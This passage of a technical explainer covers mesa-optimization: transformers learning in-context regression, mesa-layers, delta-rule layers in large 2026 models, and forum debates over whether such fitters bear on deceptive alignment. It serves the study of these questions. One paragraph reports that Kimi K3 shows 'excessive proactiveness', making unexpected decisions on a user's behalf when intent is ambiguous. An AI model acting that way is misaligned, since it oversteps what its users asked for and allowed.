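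The network predicted less accurately than it could have, and the reason confirms the proposed mechanism. Its first layer joins every pair of neighbors, including unrelated ones such as *y*₁ and *x*₂. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 6 contains two examples of doubling, (1, 2) and (3, 6), but the network also fits the false pair (2, 3), which lowers the best-fitting slope from 2 to about 1.86. A set of *n* examples contains *n* − 1 such false pairs. As a result, the error rises briefly before it falls as examples are added, a pattern called early ascent that also occurs in large language models. An ordinary least-squares program showed the same rise when given the same overlapping pairs. Placing a specially trained separator token between the examples improved the predictions considerably, with the rest of the network unchanged.

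### When training reaches gradient descent

These experiments show what training produced in particular runs. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a much simpler case, when training must produce a model that performs gradient descent in context. The proof covers one linear attention layer and noiseless systems in which each coordinate of the state evolves separately and never changes in size. It also assumes that the layer's weights start in a convenient diagonal pattern and that training takes infinitely small steps.

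Under these assumptions, the result of training depends on the distribution of each sequence's first state. For example, if the coordinates of that state are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, training converges to a layer that performs one step of gradient descent on the least-squares loss, starting from an estimate of zero.

Such a layer can still predict badly. With normally distributed first states, its predictions average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the context. For a coordinate of size *x*, a long context makes the prediction equal to the correct value times *cx*², where *c* is the learned step size. A perfect prediction needs *c* = 1/*x*², which varies between sequences, but the layer has only one *c*. The value that minimizes the average squared error is the average of *x*⁴ divided by the average of *x*⁶. For a standard normal distribution,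 this is 3/15, or 1/5. Since *x*² averages 1, the ratio of the prediction to the correct value, *cx*², also averages 1/5. The few sequences with large values dominate the squared error and push the step size down. If every sequence instead starts with a single nonzero coordinate of a fixed size, one step size works for all of them and the layer predicts perfectly.

Zheng and colleagues also proved that if the first state is always all ones, training does not arrive at plain gradient descent unless the researchers block changes to the off-diagonal weights. In simulations without this restriction, the weight matrices kept strong diagonals but also had other nonzero entries, which suggests gradient descent with a preconditioner. Simulations with ordinary random starting weights gave something close to gradient descent with a different step size for each coordinate. This training seems to commonly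 produce some gradient-based method, but plain gradient descent requires rather special data.

### Least squares as a built-in layer

If trained transformers need several layers to approximate a least-squares solution, programmers can give them a layer that computes it directly. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* introduced such a layer, the mesa-layer. Like ordinary attention, it turns each token into a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*. At every token it then finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

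½ Σᵢ ‖*v*ᵢ − Φ*k*ᵢ‖² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²

over all the keys and values so far, and outputs Φ*q*. The second term is a regularizer, which keeps the entries of Φ small so that the layer doesn't fit noise too closely. Training sets its strength, 1/λ. With single numbers, the regularizer simply adds 1/λ to the sum of squares in the least-squares formula. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a 1/λ of 0.5 lowers the slope from 10/5 = 2 to 10/5.5, or about 1.82.

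On the simulated systems, a two-layer network with one softmax attention layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than standard seven-layer transformers. But the original mesa-layer had to process tokens one at a time, which made training slow on modern chips. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that handles many tokens in parallel and gradually forgets old data. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution in repeated steps and can stop once the remaining error is small enough, so some texts take more steps than others. Unlike the learned regression layer, the MesaNet layer monitors its progress, so it fits the usual idea of an optimizer better. It isn't a learned optimizer, though, because programmers wrote the procedure.

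The group trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights on ordinary text. At each size, the MesaNets predicted text better than other recurrent networks, which read a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory, and better than a transformer of the same general design. They were worse than transformers at recalling details from the context. The extra accuracy also takes more computation, because the layer's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of solver steps, and the speed tests used 15 or 30 steps.

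### One gradient step per token

The delta rule is a cheaper way to build in a regression. A layer that uses it, known as DeltaNet, keeps a memory matrix *S* that should return the right value when multiplied by a key. For each new token, the layer takes one gradient step on the squared error ½‖*Sk*ₜ − *v*ₜ‖²:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ − βₜ(*S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ − *v*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ

The step size β lies between 0 and 1. If the key has length 1, the step moves the stored value a fraction β of the way to the new one. Suppose the memory is empty and β is 0.8. After the layer stores 10 under such a key, the memory returns 8 for that key. If the layer then stores 20 under the same key, the error is 20 − 8 = 12, so the layer adds 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 and the memory returns 17.6. If the layer did not subtract the value already stored, it would add 16 to 8 and the memory would return 24.

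The delta rule takes one step to fit only the latest pair, whereas the mesa-layer finds the best fit to all the pairs. A plain DeltaNet also has no quick way to clear its memory when the subject changes. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) added a gate α that shrinks the old memory before each update. An α near 0 erases the memory, and an α near 1 leaves the plain delta rule. In models with 1.3 billion weights, the gate raised accuracy from 18.6% to 92.2% at finding a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens. But forgetting lowered accuracy on a simpler retrieval test with about 8,000 tokens, where plain DeltaNet scored 98.8% and the gated version 91.8%.

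Test-time training layers generalize the idea by replacing the matrix with a small model that the layer trains as it processes the sequence. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes one version with a linear inner model and another with a two-layer network. Ordinary training, the outer loop, sets the inner model's starting weights and helps determine its step size.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, found evidence that the performance of two such designs, LaCT and ViTTT, does not come from the inner model fitting the data. They retrained the models from scratch with the inner step reversed, so that every update made the fit worse. The language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and results on two image tasks hardly changed. Taking extra inner steps in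 the original models improved the fit but worsened the predictions. This second result is less surprising, since the rest of the network had adapted to a fixed number of steps.

Liu and colleagues explain that the inner loop mixes information from earlier tokens, much as linear attention does, and that training can compensate for a reversed sign by reversing the values. The objective written into a layer may therefore not be what makes the layer useful. The result may not hold for DeltaNet, which they did not test. If the delta rule were reversed, the memory would return (1 + β) times the old value minus β times the new one. Training could flip the sign of the new value, but the old value would still grow, whereas the normal rule shrinks it.

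### Delta-rule layers in large language models

By 2026, these layers had moved from experiments into very large models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next had a Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, and *FlashQLA* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) traces the design from there to the Qwen3.8 series. Moonshot developed a variant, Kimi Delta Attention, for its Kimi Linear model. The variant has a separate forgetting rate for each row of the memory matrix, instead of Gated DeltaNet's single rate for the whole matrix (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026).

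The figures below come from that report, the Qwen and Kimi model cards, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026).

| Model | Total weights | Weights active per token | Layers with a delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 of 93 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 69 of 92 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 6 billion | 3 of every 4 |
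| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 80 billion | 3 billion | 3 of every 4 |

The remaining layers use full attention or a sparse version of it, because a memory of fixed size can't reproduce every earlier token exactly. The Qwen Team compared three test models with 25 billion weights each. The one with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for the one with full attention throughout. The third, which used attention to only the last 128 tokens in those layers, averaged 51.2%. The team notes that the comparison doesn't isolate which component caused the improvement, so it doesn't prove that the inner regression helps.

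### What design settles and what it leaves to training

In a DeltaNet, programmers choose the form of the objective, which is the squared error between *Sk* and *v*, and the method of reducing it, but training determines what the keys and values represent, based on what helps to predict text. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, learned matrices compute the keys, values and queries from the current token's activations, and others compute the step size and the forgetting rate. A key might represent a character's name and the value the room she is in, or both might represent something with no simple description.

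The candidates are memory matrices, and their score depends on vectors that the network computes from its input. The chosen matrix affects how the model processes later tokens in the same text, but this effect often fades. Lin and colleagues found that in the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen model, the gates in 80.7% of the memory heads shrank old contents to less than a twenty-thousandth of their original size within 8,000 tokens. The built-in regression is therefore a data-fitting optimizer with a short reach. These limits apply to the layer, not the whole model. A memory matrix can hold part of a plan as easily as a fact about a character, and other layers can use either to choose an action.

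In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues discussed built-in optimizers, which they called hard-coded optimization. They suggested that a learned optimizer may have less to contribute if programmers supply a search procedure and training supplies only the objective. Their example was Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. Delta-rule layers leave even less to training, since the form of the objective is fixed too. The two-layer network with a mesa-layer gives the suggestion some support, because one built-in solver did the work of several learned layers. However, the solver replaced only learned regression. A layer that solves least-squares problems does not make a learned planner less useful, so this kind of hard-coding offers little protection against the optimizers that worried Hubinger and colleagues most.

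The faults that researchers have traced to the inner fitting in these experiments are prediction errors, such as the false pairs in few-shot tasks and the estimates that were five times too small. Kimi's announcement of K3 does list a problem closer to safety, which it calls "excessive proactiveness". When a user's intent is ambiguous, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. The company attributes this to having emphasized long, difficult tasks in training, not to the delta-rule layers, and advises developers who need firm boundaries to state them in the model's instructions.

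## The dispute over whether a regression fitter is the optimizer to worry about

The dispute is over whether the single regression layer is the kind of learned optimizer that safety researchers had been worrying about. Few people dispute what the layer computes. The argument began on LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers discuss new work. In December 2022, the user LawrenceC summarized the first version of von Oswald and colleagues' paper there, in *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. A commenter, davidad, thought readers could easily miss the main point, that the result was "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

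Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave no concrete examples of learned optimizers in 2019. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of their work, predicted that learned optimizers would arise mainly in more advanced systems than those of the time, and that producing one sooner would probably take an artificial setup designed for the purpose. Training a small network only on regression problems is close to such a setup. LawrenceC thought that earlier networks, which learn from rewards in their context, had already shown mesa-optimization, and that the interesting new finding was the mechanism. Von Oswald joined the discussion and agreed that his group had explained the mechanism only for networks made entirely of attention layers.

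### What the objective is about

Another commenter agreed that the network runs an optimization process but denied that this was the main point. Most of what makes optimizers worrying, such as a tendency to seek power, depends on the function they optimize. The worry applies if the function is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outputs by their predicted real-world consequences. The word here describes only how an objective assigns scores, not the ethical theory of right action. A consequentialist optimizer is therefore an outcome-directed one.

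LawrenceC answered that the 2019 definition contains no such condition, so davidad had used the term correctly. The condition would also exclude ordinary gradient descent, a standard example of an optimizer, because it does not grade a network's weights by their effects on the world. An older LessWrong comment had similarly pointed out that gradient descent searches over settings of a network, not over future histories of the world.

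The critic knew the definition and thought it missed the danger. The example was a model that contains something that minimizes

*L*(*x*) = (*x*² − 2)²

*L* is lowest when *x* is the square root of 2 or its negative. If the search starts at *x* = 1, the slope of *L* is −4, so a step of size 0.1 moves *x* to 1.4 and lowers *L* from 1 to 0.0016. Further steps only move *x* closer to the square root of 2, about 1.41421. The critic concluded that "most functions are perfectly safe to optimize."

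This is right about the program, but the function alone does not make it safe. An agent that chose between actions and wanted as many decimals as possible might have a use for more computers. The program cannot choose to acquire them because its candidates are numbers. The same is true of the regression layer, whose candidates are linear models.

The critic also accepted that gradient descent on weights is an optimizer. But the critic argued that if nothing in the training evaluates what different policies do in the real world, training will probably produce a network that mimics its data rather than one that finds new and powerful policies. This argument applies to training on text prediction but not to reinforcement learning, which scores a network on what its actions achieve.

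By this point the two sides mostly agreed about the facts. LawrenceC accepted that these transformers do not seek power and that the paper was not direct evidence for networks that do. The paper should change the minds only of people who had dismissed power-seeking networks because they thought a network could not run any optimizer.

### Two programs that take the same steps

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a separate objection, which questioned whether the layer has an objective at all rather than what that objective is about.

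Suppose someone has measured the same quantity three times and got 1, 1 and 4, and we want the single number *w* that fits these measurements best. Program A accepts any loss function *L* as an input. It nudges *w* by a tiny amount ε, checks how much the loss changes, and moves *w* in the direction that lowers it:

*w* ← *w* − η (*L*(*w* + ε) − *L*(*w*)) / ε

Program B has no input for a loss function. It repeats one fixed update:

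*w* ← *w* + η (average measurement − *w*)

If *L* is half the average squared error, its slope is *w* minus the average measurement, so the two programs take practically the same steps. With a small step size η, both settle at 2, the mean. Program B always gives 2, but program A's result depends on its loss. It settles around 1, the median, if the loss is the average absolute error, and around 2.5, halfway between the extremes, if the loss is the largest single error.

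According to nostalgebraist, the transformers in the paper are like program B. They apply a formula that happens to be the gradient of the squared error, and they contain no machinery for taking the gradient of anything else. They do "gradient descent on squared error" as one fixed operation. They don't combine a general method, gradient descent, with a separate objective, squared error, that someone could swap for another. One could probably build a similar layer for the absolute error, nostalgebraist added, but it would be another program of B's type. (It would also need a nonlinear part. The update for absolute error uses only the sign of each error, which a linear attention layer can't compute.)

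On this view, an optimizer must be retargetable, meaning it can pursue a different objective when only the part that represents the objective changes. Without that requirement, nostalgebraist argued, the word "optimizer" is meaningless because every program optimizes some function. We can always invent a function that gives the highest score to whatever the program does.

The claim that it is empty to call the regression layer an optimizer is too strong. The hypothesis that the layer takes gradient steps on the squared error predicted its weights and its failures on large inputs, which a function made up afterwards to fit its behavior could not have done. And nostalgebraist agreed that it is meaningful to describe the layer as implementing gradient descent on this one loss.

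The charge fits another 2022 paper much better. In it, Dai and colleagues argued that GPT models secretly perform gradient descent when they learn from a prompt. They rewrote the attention formula as a set of initial parameters plus a "meta-gradient update". Blaine (2023), in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, pointed out that any linear attention layer can be rewritten this way, and that Dai and colleagues never identified the function whose gradient this was supposed to be. Blaine compared their argument to calling a rock in a pipe an optimizer because it reduces the flow of water. Dai and colleagues also compared the model's attention patterns after prompting with those after one step of training on the same examples. The similarity reached at most 0.687, where 1 would be a perfect match.

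Retargetability also has a drawback as a criterion, because it excludes programs that many people would call optimizers. The least-squares solver in the mesa-layer, for example, can't accept another kind of loss. The 2019 definition is also strict, since it requires an explicitly represented objective. Presumably no part of the human brain stores a function that the person then maximizes. A strict reading would therefore exclude people, even though they are the usual example of an optimization process (evolution) producing beings with goals of their own.

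### How much retargeting is enough

LawrenceC found the criterion sensible and linked to the objection in the post. LawrenceC then asked whether a transformer circuit would meet the criterion if the prompt could switch it between three losses, the absolute error, the squared error and the largest error. Another question was whether the circuit would still qualify if no prompt could switch it but changing one value inside the network could. LawrenceC also asked how much of the circuit we can change before we have built a new one instead of retargeting the old one, and suspected that there might be no clear cutoff.

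We can build the three-way circuit from programs like B. The resulting program, C, has three fixed updates and a switch between them. One update moves *w* toward the average, one moves it up or down according to how many measurements lie on each side, and one moves it toward the farthest measurement. C gives the same answers as A on the three losses in LawrenceC's question, but not on a fourth loss that is ten times as large for guessing too low as for guessing too high by the same amount. A's answer rises to about 4, while C's switch has no setting for this loss.

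Whether the switch is in the prompt or the weights affects who can use it, but C is a list of three procedures either way. Retargetability therefore seems to be a matter of degree that depends on how many objectives a system can take on and how large a change each one needs. The last part of LawrenceC's question is harder to answer. We can turn B into a program that finds the median by replacing each difference with its sign, but B is so short that this tiny edit changes both the objective and the method.

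The criterion has a consequence for safety. Suppose *w* is the setting of a heater, and *L*(*w*) predicts the room's temperature at that setting and returns its distance from 20 degrees. Program A, without any changes, now searches for an action by its predicted result. A fixed regression update can't be used this way. Finding a general search procedure inside a network would therefore be more worrying than finding a regression layer, even if the network had so far used the procedure only to fit data. The procedure might also be more useful, since developers might be able to give it an objective of their choice.

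### The safety argument that lost ground

One commenter in the thread conceded that these optimizers are not consequentialist, since they only improve the fit of an internal model to the data in the context. The commenter explained why the result still matters for the debate about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. One argument against that possibility was that networks would not learn an internal optimization algorithm at all, because it would be inefficient or because training does not favor such structures. The regression result counts against this argument. It does not count against another argument, that training need not favor optimizers with goals about the world over optimizers that only improve a model's accuracy.

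*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* makes the first argument in terms of efficiency. Search uses a lot of computation and memory, and a network has a fixed amount of computation, so training should usually find something else. A major reason to expect learned optimizers is that a search procedure with a simple objective makes a short program, but training doesn't strongly push a network to be a short program.

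A 2025 post, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, instead argues from the structure of networks that evolution and training build different things. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone and compares training to evolution, which gave humans desires that no longer serve reproduction. Optimization needs a loop that produces a candidate, evaluates it and repeats. A gene can easily give rise to a loop because it helps build a neuron that fires again and again. A transformer uses each weight only once per forward pass, so every repetition needs its own weights. Gradient descent would have to create these matching parts together, but it favors changes that help on their own.

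The post breaks off because its author found the regression paper and thought it refuted the argument. Commenters then worked out what had gone wrong. An attention layer is already close to a gradient step, so no layer has to learn the operation from scratch. Each step also reduces the error by itself, so training reinforces it even if no other layer does anything similar. In the earlier hand calculation, for example, the first of the two layers halves the error on its own.

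The author later returned to the original view, arguing that a strange variant of gradient descent in simplified one-layer transformers, trained on very particular problems, doesn't show that loops are easy to learn in general. This is partly right. Methods in which every step improves the answer avoid the coordination problem, but a tree search has to list several options before comparing them, and the list is useless without the comparison. However, deeper networks also learned iterative fitting methods, so the evidence extends beyond one-layer transformers. The argument also applies only within a single forward pass. A language model that reasons in text runs many passes, each using the text produced by earlier ones, so it can propose several options and compare them without any loop in its weights.

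How much the first argument was weakened also depends on how surprising the regression result was. Blaine had hoped for an accidental mesa-optimizer and was disappointed. One gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, so it is not very surprising that a linear layer can represent it, although Blaine credited the researchers with showing that training finds it. The researchers had also trained the network on regression, so the regression algorithm was not accidental, unlike the in-context learning of language models.

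Blaine also thought, like Shen and colleagues, that examples in a prompt often just help a language model recognize the task. After three questions about capitals with their answers, a model asked for the capital of Germany doesn't need to fit anything, because it already knows the answer. The examples only make clear that the user wants an answer rather than, for instance, another question. In a regression problem there is no such doubt about the task. This agrees with nostalgebraist's point that if language models work out the objective from the context, a layer with one fixed objective can't explain how they do it. The later experiments on simulated systems answer part of the complaint about accidents, because next-token training alone produced a regression method there, but they don't answer the part about working out the task.

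Cohen and Hutter have since defended the second argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they argue that even advanced systems trained to imitate would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that turns dangerous. A regression fitter is a subroutine with something like its own objective, so it makes the general idea of such subroutines less strange. But training produces the fitter because it improves predictions, and this gives no reason to think that training would favor a subroutine with plans. The 2022 reply that conceded the point still predicted that someone would find consequentialist optimizers in Decision Transformers, networks that choose actions to reach a requested reward. Networks that plan ahead in games are the closest test of that prediction.

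### Defining the term by harm

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, which came out of a training program for alignment researchers in the winter of 2022, argues that the 2019 definition is very hard to apply to most networks. Someone could argue that linear regression searches according to an objective, or that an attention layer does, because it scans many inputs and reweights them. The post grants that this may "technically" meet the criterion but considers it an unhelpful way to think about transformers. It proposes asking instead whether a model can do the kind of mesa-optimization that matters, the kind that would let it develop long-term plans with catastrophic results.

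The post describes a scale of such abilities, and a regression layer isn't on it. At the lower end is a language model that reasons step by step over a long context. In the middle is one with a good memory, which can write down a plan and act on it later. At the upper end is an AI that would simulate large parts of the world, including how many people would react to a political event, and pick the plan with the best simulated outcome for its objective. The first two are now ordinary products, but the third is still imaginary.

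The scale is gradual because, according to the post, optimization in networks is likely to be messy. The post compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who can't examine many continuations and relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of careful analysis. If networks work like this, there will be no moment at which a model starts to optimize, and looking for a clean search module inside it may be futile. The post predicted, for example, that networks trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) would not rediscover the textbook algorithms. A commenter objected that, according to the regression papers, models may be doing literal gradient descent. The reply called these papers an initial hypothesis more than a finding. That was fair for language models but too dismissive of the single-layer case, where the weights match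 those for gradient descent. A commenter then defended the papers by citing 12-layer transformers that had learned to fit small neural networks in context about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent.

Defining mesa-optimizers by the harm they could cause prevents false alarms about line fitting, but the definition depends on what a model can do, regardless of its aims. It would include a capable planner with good aims and exclude the agent that heads for red objects instead of doors, since nothing that agent does in a small maze could be catastrophic. Yet that agent is the standard illustration of an inner alignment failure. A model could also become a mesa-optimizer without any change to its weights, when developers connect it to a memory. The definition may still be useful for deciding which systems need precautions, but it is a poor way to describe an algorithm.

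### Which disagreements concern risk

Each side in these debates applies a different test, and the tests give different results even for simple systems.

| Test | Regression layer | Program A | Maze planner | World-simulating AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for high scores on an explicit objective | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can take on another objective | Not another loss | Yes | Depends on its design | Depends on its design |
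| Scores states of the world, real or simulated | No | Only if its loss does | Yes | Yes |
| Can plan a long-term catastrophe | No | No | No | Yes |

The dispute about the first test is almost entirely about words. Whichever answer we choose for the regression layer, we expect it to make the same predictions and do no harm. The dispute over whether "mesa-optimizer" should mean only the systems that pass the last test is also about words. In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter complained that people say "mesa-optimizer" when they mean a misaligned one, and then report that nobody has found any. Even a narrower term would not cover every failure. In one experiment, a small network pursued the wrong thing without any explicit search, learning to go to the nearest key in a game that rewarded opening chests.

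In the same discussion, one participant held that much of the safety concern disappears if consequentialist mesa-optimizers never arise. Another replied that any general AI agent built with deep learning will almost by definition be one, because it will search internally for actions. The regression experiments can't settle this disagreement, since those networks didn't have to choose actions. It depends on whether useful general capability requires systems that choose actions based on their long-term consequences, and Drexler holds that it does not.

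## An experiment on how many tasks it takes to learn a general fitting rule

Hubinger and colleagues proposed dividing work among AI services with restricted tasks because they expected search to be useful mainly in varied environments. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a limited set of regression problems. The networks memorized the problems when there were few of them, but learned a rule that also fits new problems when there were tens of thousands. Variety did favor a general method, but all of these problems belong to one narrow task, so restricting a system to a narrow task is not enough to prevent it from learning a general method.

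### When an internal search pays off

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The base optimizer has a budget of *P* bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can spend them on tuning the network's fixed responses, or on building an optimizer into the network that works out a response when it runs. Suppose the environment contains *N* instances, such as *N* mazes, and each needs a completely different policy. If the learned optimizer applies *x* bits to each instance and costs *f*(*x*) bits to build, each instance receives a total of

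(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

The tuning has to cover all *N* instances, so each gets only an *N*th of what remains after the optimizer is built. The network runs its search afresh on each instance, so each gets the full *x*. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training selects the *x* that gives the largest total of this tuning share and *x*. As *N* grows, the tuning share shrinks toward zero, which favors search.

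They give no numbers, so for illustration, let *P* be 100 and let *f*(*x*) be 36 + *x*² for any *x* above 0, with *f*(0) = 0. Any search then takes a fixed 36 bits, and strengthening it takes progressively more bits. For *x* above 0, the total is (64 − *x*²)/*N* + *x*, which is largest at *x* = *N*/2 until *x* reaches 8, where all 100 bits are used.

| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* above 0 | Total with an optimizer | Total without one |
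|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 12 | 6 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

With 10 mazes, tuning a separate response to each is better than using a learned optimizer. The two methods are equally good at 12 mazes, and the optimizer is better with more than 12.

The switch at 12 instances depends on the 36 bits needed to start building any search. If *f*(*x*) were just *x*², a little search would help even with a single instance, since *x* = 0.5 gives 100.25 bits, compared with 100 without search. Restricting tasks can therefore rule out learned optimizers completely only if even a little search takes many bits to build. For regression it probably takes few, because an attention layer is already close to a gradient step.

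Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and commenters on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* questioned two of its assumptions. The first is that the cost *f*(*x*) does not depend on *N*, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. One commenter thought this false for almost any real optimizer, including humans, because a practical search relies on built-in knowledge of its domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way roads is hard in general but easy if no route ever loops back. The reply conceded that *f*(*x*) is only roughly independent of *N*. The second assumption is that different tasks need completely different policies. Another commenter pointed out that the language model GPT-2 handled many tasks with the same prediction policy. On this view, *N* should count the different solutions an environment requires,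 not the problems in it.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed task restriction only as a way to prevent learned optimizers. It would not improve the objectives of any that arose anyway.

### Memorized rules and a general one

In the regression experiment, the hidden rule in each problem is a list of eight weights. The output is the weighted sum of eight input numbers, plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The network reads up to 16 examples that follow one rule and predicts each output from the examples before it. Researchers in this area call each rule a task, though in the 2019 model it would be an instance.

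Earlier experiments drew a new rule for every training sequence. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed set of rules from a normal distribution and reused them with new inputs and noise. They trained their main network, which had eight layers, on 128 million sequences. With 16,384 rules, each rule appeared in about 7,800 sequences.

They compared the network with two predictors. The first averages the training rules, weighting each in proportion to exp(−*E*/2σ²), where *E* is the sum of the rule's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor can do better on the training rules. The second is ridge regression, which is the best choice when every rule is a new draw from the normal distribution.

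An example with a single input number shows how the memorizing predictor differs from ridge regression. Suppose the only training rules are to multiply by 1 and to multiply by 4, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow a new rule, doubling. The first training rule has a total squared error of 5 and the second has 20. Their weights are proportional to *e*⁻¹⁰ and *e*⁻⁴⁰, so nearly all the weight goes to the first rule, and the memorizing predictor predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression finds a slope of 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7. If doubling had been among the training rules, the memorizing predictor would have predicted 6.0 and been more accurate than ridge regression.

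With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor, doing as well as possible on the training rules and badly on new ones drawn from the normal distribution. With more rules, they increasingly outperformed the memorizing predictor on new rules but did worse than it on the training rules.

To find where the behavior changed, the researchers trained on two and four times as many sequences without adding any rules. More training on the same rules should favor memorizing, and it did with up to 16,384 (2¹⁴) rules. With 32,768 (2¹⁵) or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression. The threshold therefore marks where further training starts to move the network toward ridge regression rather than memorizing. Networks trained on far fewer rules could already solve new problems to some extent.

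This is odd because the base objective rewards memorizing at any finite number of rules, so a network that matches ridge regression gets a worse training score than it could have. The 32,768 rules did not fill the space densely enough to make the two predictors agree, since the memorizing predictor was still clearly worse on new rules.

Another test used rules that lay between two training rules, scaled to the average length of the pair. At the midpoint, a transformer trained on 32 rules did no better than the memorizing predictor. One trained on 1,024 rules did better but fell short of ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression. To test whether the transformer had merely stored its rules imprecisely, the researchers built a memorizing predictor with blurred rules, using the amount of blur that worked best on new problems. Transformers trained on 8,192 or more rules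 still beat it.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32. This growth was slow compared with the number of rules needed to cover the space, which rises exponentially. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate. A small four-layer network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Hubinger and colleagues had expected larger models to be more likely to contain optimizers because they can represent more algorithms, though they also noted that limited size favors compressed solutions. The second effect was stronger in this experiment, since a network with more room to memorize rules needed more variety before it stopped memorizing.

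### Why networks stop memorizing, and for how long

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller version of the experiment, with two-layer networks and half the noise, and tracked how the networks changed during training. By the end, networks trained on up to 128 rules had memorized them, while those trained on 362 or more matched ridge regression. But the networks trained on 16 to 128 rules had first moved toward ridge regression and then away from it.

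Carroll and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing is more accurate on the training rules, but the network has to store them all, whereas ridge regression works the same way however many there are. On their account, the network favors the simpler method early in training and the more accurate one later. To measure complexity, they estimated how much a network's error rises when its weights change slightly. As they expected, the memorizing networks became more complex as the number of rules grew, and became more complex than the ridge networks at about the point where the detour began. But the memorizing networks' complexity leveled off above 32 rules, which the explanation doesn't predict.

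Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the tradeoff into a formula. After *T* training steps, the log odds that favor memorizing over the general method are

γ*T*¹⁻ᵅ Δ*L* − Δ*C*

Here Δ*L* is memorizing's advantage in training error and Δ*C* is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each method needs. The formula has three fitted constants: γ and α, which determine how fast evidence accumulates, and an exponent inside Δ*C*. In the regression experiments, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average.

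The formula implies that memorizing takes disproportionately longer to return as the number of rules grows. For example, let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. If Δ*L* is 0.1 and Δ*C* is 10, the two sides balance after 10,000 steps, when the square root of *T* is 100. If more rules double Δ*C* and halve Δ*L*, they balance after 160,000 steps, when the square root of *T* is 400. An apparent threshold could therefore be the number of rules at which training runs end before memorizing returns.

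Raventós and colleagues had evidence against this, since the threshold did not move when they trained their small network for four times as long. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks that predicted the colors of balls drawn from urns drifted slowly toward memorizing, even at high diversity. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise reports a threshold that rises with more training, in networks that predicted Markov chains, which are sequences where the chances for the next symbol depend only on the current one.

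Later work on Markov chains suggests that both sides may be partly right, because there are two thresholds. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found that two-layer networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them without ever learning the full general method. Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the networks learned the general method first and memorized the chains later. Above 7,000, they apparently never memorize the chains, because they can't store so many. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how quickly the time to memorization grows with the number of chains.

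The lower threshold depends on which part of the network learns faster. When the researchers slowed learning in the general circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. With 94 chains, some networks learned the general method and others didn't, although they differed only in their random starting weights.

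The 2019 model leaves this out. There, *P* adds the same amount, *P*/*N*, to the totals with and without an optimizer. Once *P* is large enough to produce the optimizer, longer training doesn't change the choice between having one and not, but in the experiments it can reverse that choice.

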